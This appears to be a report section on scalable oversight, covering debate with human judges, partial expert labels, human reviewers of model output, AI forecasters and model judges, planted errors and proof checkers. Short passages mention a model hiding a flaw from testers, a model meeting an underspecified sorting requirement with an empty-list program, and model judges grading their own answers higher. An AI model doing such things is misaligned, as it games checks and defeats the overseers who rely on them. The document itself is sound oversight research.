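All three improvements with debate were statistically significant. But the judges began below the 50% expected by chance, and those who judged alone finished only slightly above it, at 57.6% (53 of 92 people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 67%). Debate corrected some false beliefs without making individual judges reliable. Letting judges talk to one another after the debate did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and had no domain experts check them, so some of the reference labels may be wrong.

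Judges' confidence helped indicate who did well in this study, whereas expertise can't explain the differences because the researchers recruited non-experts. Of the people who read a debate on the question they were judging, 61.3% were right afterwards. Among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74% were right. Raising the cut-off to 85 left only 28% of the judges and barely improved accuracy, to 75%. People who were unsure before the debate gained slightly more from it, but that difference may be due to chance.

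Each participant judged only one debate, so the study could not show whether some people are consistently better judges. A laboratory could find out by giving candidate judges a series of debates with known answers.

Carro and colleagues also tried AI models as judges. Before reading any debate, GPT-5.2 was right on 84.8% of the statements and Claude Sonnet 4 on 85.3%. Debate raised GPT-5.2 to 90.4% and lowered Claude to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant. For these statements, a laboratory would get better labels by asking GPT-5.2 directly than by showing people a debate. That probably works only because the facts were in the model's training data.

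### Experts who can only rule answers out

A cardiologist who can't say what is wrong with a patient may still be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from partial judgments like this one.

Suppose a model chooses among four possible diagnoses, each from a different specialty. For each case, the laboratory picks one of the four at random and asks a specialist in that field whether it is correct. About a quarter of the time the specialist says yes, which gives a complete reference label. Otherwise the laboratory learns only that one option is wrong. Because it picked at random, each of the three wrong options was equally likely to be the one ruled out.

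Let A be the model's accuracy. When the model is right, it never chooses the option that the specialist ruled out. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the three wrong options, so it has a one-in-three chance of having chosen that one. The share of cases in which it avoids the ruled-out option, q, is therefore

q = A + (1 − A) × 2/3 = (A + 2) / 3

Solving for A gives

A = 3q − 2

If the model chooses the ruled-out option in 10% of cases, q is 0.90 and the model's accuracy is 70%, which can be calculated without anyone diagnosing those patients.

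Ruling out one option provides less information than naming the right one, so the laboratory needs more cases. To match the precision of n complete labels, it needs (1 + 2/A) × n cases with a ruled-out option, where A is the model's accuracy. This is 3.9 times as many cases for a model with 70% accuracy and 3.2 times as many for one with 90%. Yin and colleagues also give formulas for combining the two types of label, so the laboratory can also use the quarter of cases that have a complete answer.

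The specialists have to be very reliable, because the formula triples any error in q. Suppose the model is 90% accurate and specialists, when asked about the correct diagnosis, reject it one time in ten. About 3% of all their rejections are then mistaken. If their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the estimate is 82%.

The method also needs someone to write a list of options that includes the right answer. A free-text answer has no such list, but if it crosses several fields, a laboratory could still ask each specialist to check their own part for errors. One confirmed error would be enough to reject the answer. If nobody found one, the answer could still contain an error that lies outside every specialist's part. For example, it might recommend a drug that is safe for patients with heart disease or kidney disease alone but dangerous for patients with both.

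### What a reviewer adds to a good model

When a model is usually right, a reviewer's own accuracy matters less than whether they change the right answers. Suppose a reviewer fixes 60% of a model's errors but also spoils 5% of its correct answers. For 1,000 answers, the results depend on how good the model is:

| Model's accuracy | Errors fixed | Correct answers spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
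| 70% | 180 | 35 | 84.5% |
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 91.5% |
| 96% | 24 | 48 | 93.6% |

The same reviewer greatly improves the weakest model's accuracy but lowers the strongest model's. The reviewer would improve a model that is 96% accurate only if they changed fewer than 2.5% of its correct answers to wrong ones.

Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, studied this problem in the records of an accounting system made by their employer. A model sorts transactions into categories, and a bookkeeper confirms or corrects each result. Over six months, 483 bookkeepers made 541,621 of these decisions and left the model's answer unchanged 71% of the time. Sinha and Pandey argue that the most valuable reviewers correct the model when, and only when, it is wrong.

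A correction counted as good if no other reviewer later reversed it. By this measure, working style was a misleading guide to quality. Reviewers who scored high on a profile that rewarded steady work and few second thoughts had 68.8% of their corrections survive, compared with 98.7% for those who scored low. Survival barely changed with length of service, staying between 98.5% and 99.4% from the first week to beyond the sixteenth.

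The most striking comparison in Sinha and Pandey's paper is between two groups of reviewers who rarely changed their minds: "experts", whose corrections survived 99.2% of the time, and an "overconfident" group, whose corrections survived 5.2% of the time. The comparison is weaker than it looks because they formed the groups by survival rate, which made a large gap inevitable. The overconfident group must also have made very few of the corrections, since the overall survival rate was around 99%.

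The records suggest a better use of reviewers' time. Sinha and Pandey trained a second model to predict which answers a person would correct, then selected the 20% most likely to be corrected. Reviewers had corrected 92.5% of these. The other 80%, which the system would have accepted automatically, contained 29.1% of all corrections. Selecting by the first model's confidence would have missed 36.3% of corrections. A laboratory could use the same approach to keep reviewers from spoiling answers that are almost certainly right. It would still need to send them a random sample of the unselected answers, because a model trained on reviewers' corrections can't learn about mistakes that reviewers overlook.

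### Mixed groups of people and models

A laboratory can also count the model as one member of a panel instead of letting a person overrule it. Pooling judgments works well among people. Across 1,333 written cases in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, the right diagnosis was among the top three 46% of the time for one person and 76% of the time for a group of ten.

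Whether people still help on a panel with a strong model depends on how different their mistakes are. On yes-or-no questions with independent errors, the log-odds weights described earlier give a model with 95% accuracy a weight of 2.94 and a physician with 80% accuracy a weight of 1.39, so it takes three such physicians to outvote the model. If the physicians tend to make the same errors, they should each get less weight.

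Nikolas Zöller and colleagues found in 2025 that mixed groups of physicians and language models diagnosed written cases more accurately than groups of only physicians or only models. They attributed this to people and models making different kinds of mistakes. Stronger models may leave physicians with fewer mistakes to correct, so a laboratory would have to repeat the comparison with its own model.

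In other tasks, combining people and AI has often worked less well. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. Most people in such experiments see the AI's answer before deciding, so they can lose accuracy by rejecting good advice or accepting bad advice.

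After reading a debate, 105 participants in Carro's study discussed it with two AI models, each arguing for one of the two statements. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Collecting each person's judgment before they see anyone else's, as the diagnostic studies did, at least keeps one person's errors from influencing another's.

### AI forecasters as reference judges

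If people add little to a strong model, a laboratory might make an AI system the reference judge. Forecasting is the best test of this idea, because researchers can check forecasts against actual events without needing a human judge who is better than the AI.

ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, gathers recent news and combines several models' forecasts. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute warned that the confidence intervals overlapped a great deal,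 which fits a tie better than a win for AI.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the comparison was unfair. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, while the AI systems answered later questions and kept improving. The institute adjusts for how hard the questions were, but acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but research on the Good Judgment Project supports its point that forecasters do better in teams. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one forecaster noted that if enough AI systems take the test, one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

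Another objection is that AI systems may be copying the market. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with the prices and found that 442 were significantly worse. After correcting for the number of comparisons, none was demonstrably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came closest.

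This matters to a laboratory because its own questions seldom have a market price. ForecastBench runs some simple AI forecasters both with and without the market price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 points, they scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. More elaborate systems may depend less on prices, but Dominus could not test this because the developers had not published what information their systems received.

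Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and AI systems answer the same new questions. Its comparison score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two sides gave to the actual outcome. In spring 2025, a team of the best bots trailed the professional forecasters by 20 points per question, meaning the team typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points by summer 2026, a near-tie (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so choosing bots by their track record mattered as much as choosing people that way.

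For questions about public events over the next few months, a well-tested AI forecaster is about as good a reference judge as a team of professionals. These results are less informative about judging whether an AI system's code contains a hidden flaw, because forecasting skill may not carry over to a task with so few similar cases to learn from.

### Checking a model judge that may be better than people

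Outside forecasting, laboratories usually validate a model judge by comparing it with people. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, using 3,800 medical questions, each answered by five language models. Ten physicians and nine AI models graded the answers. All ten physicians worked on the same 200 questions, and smaller groups of them worked on the rest.

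On the shared questions, each physician agreed with the majority of the other nine at an average kappa of 0.709. The best model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the majority of all ten at a kappa of 0.694, so by this measure it was about as good as another physician. However, the physicians saw an answer from the original study cards while grading, which may partly explain their agreement with one another.

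Average agreement also hid two weaknesses. Four of the five models that graded their own answers scored them 8 to 16 percentage points higher than unrelated models did. Model judges also rarely declined to grade an answer. The typical physician declined to grade 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest, while Gemini 3 Flash graded every answer.

A comparison with people becomes harder to interpret as the model judge improves. Suppose a panel of physicians is right on 90% of yes-or-no items, and its errors are unrelated to the model judge's:

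| Accuracy of the model judge | Agreement with the panel | Disagreements in which the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 31% |
| 90% | 82% | 50% |
| 98% | 88% | 84% |

When the weakest model judge disagrees with the human panel, the model is usually wrong, but when the strongest one disagrees, the panel usually is. Adjusting the strongest judge to match the panel would therefore make it less accurate. Shared errors also raise agreement, so a judge with 90% accuracy that makes many of the panel's mistakes can appear better than the one with 98%.

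The laboratory can still ask people to settle specific disagreements if the model judge has to show its evidence. In the dangerous dose example, a model judge that rejects an answer can cite the new trial. A physician who had never heard of the trial can look it up, check that it is real and read what happened to the patients, which is much easier than finding it unaided. The freelancers in Recchia's experiment received only suggestions about what to research, many of which did not help. The physician should also see the best argument for the opposite verdict, because a model can cite a real trial and leave out a better one.

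Another option is to plant errors. A laboratory can multiply the dose in a medical answer by ten, or insert a security flaw into a computer program, and see whether the model judge notices. The people who plant the error know it is there, even if they couldn't have found it themselves and can't be sure the rest of the answer is right. Like any seed questions, planted errors measure only how well the judge catches mistakes of the same type, and a model trying to hide a flaw might choose one that no human tester would think of.

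### Outcomes, experiments and proof checkers

Some references need fewer human verdicts, although people still have to decide what they measure.

Human judges can most easily establish whether a predicted event happened. They can see whether an election took place without knowing as much as the AI that forecast it. But somebody has to choose the question, the deadline and the source, and rule on unclear cases, as in a prediction market. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus cancelled 30 of 327 questions. Some apparent outcomes are also just further opinions. For example, whether a bookkeeper's correction survives depends on what colleagues think of it.

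An experiment can answer a question that would otherwise depend on expert opinion. Active Site tested whether AI models help beginners in a virology laboratory by counting how many finished the tasks. The organisers still had to choose the participants, the tasks and the eight-week limit, and to define success as completing all three tasks. Measuring partial progress or testing more experienced people might have given a different result. Some questions, such as whether a dose is lethal, cannot acceptably be tested on people.

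A proof checker gives the most certain verdict. A model writes its proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. The person relying on the proof doesn't have to understand it, but they do have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means.

Suppose a laboratory asks a model to write a program that sorts lists of numbers and to prove that it works. It states the requirement as "each number in the output is at least as large as the one before". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the model can prove it. The laboratory also needed to require that the output contain exactly the same numbers as the input. A person can spot this omission without following the proof, but a proof checker can't, because it only tests the proof against the stated requirement.

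Two short conditions are enough to define correct sorting: the output must be in order and contain exactly the same items as the input. A proof that an AI agent will never leak a patient's records needs a formal definition of a leak, as well as assumptions about the hardware and what attackers can do. Security specialists may be able to judge that definition and those assumptions even when the proof is too long for them to read. Nobody has a comparable definition of a "good" medical answer, so the laboratory still needs judges to evaluate those answers.
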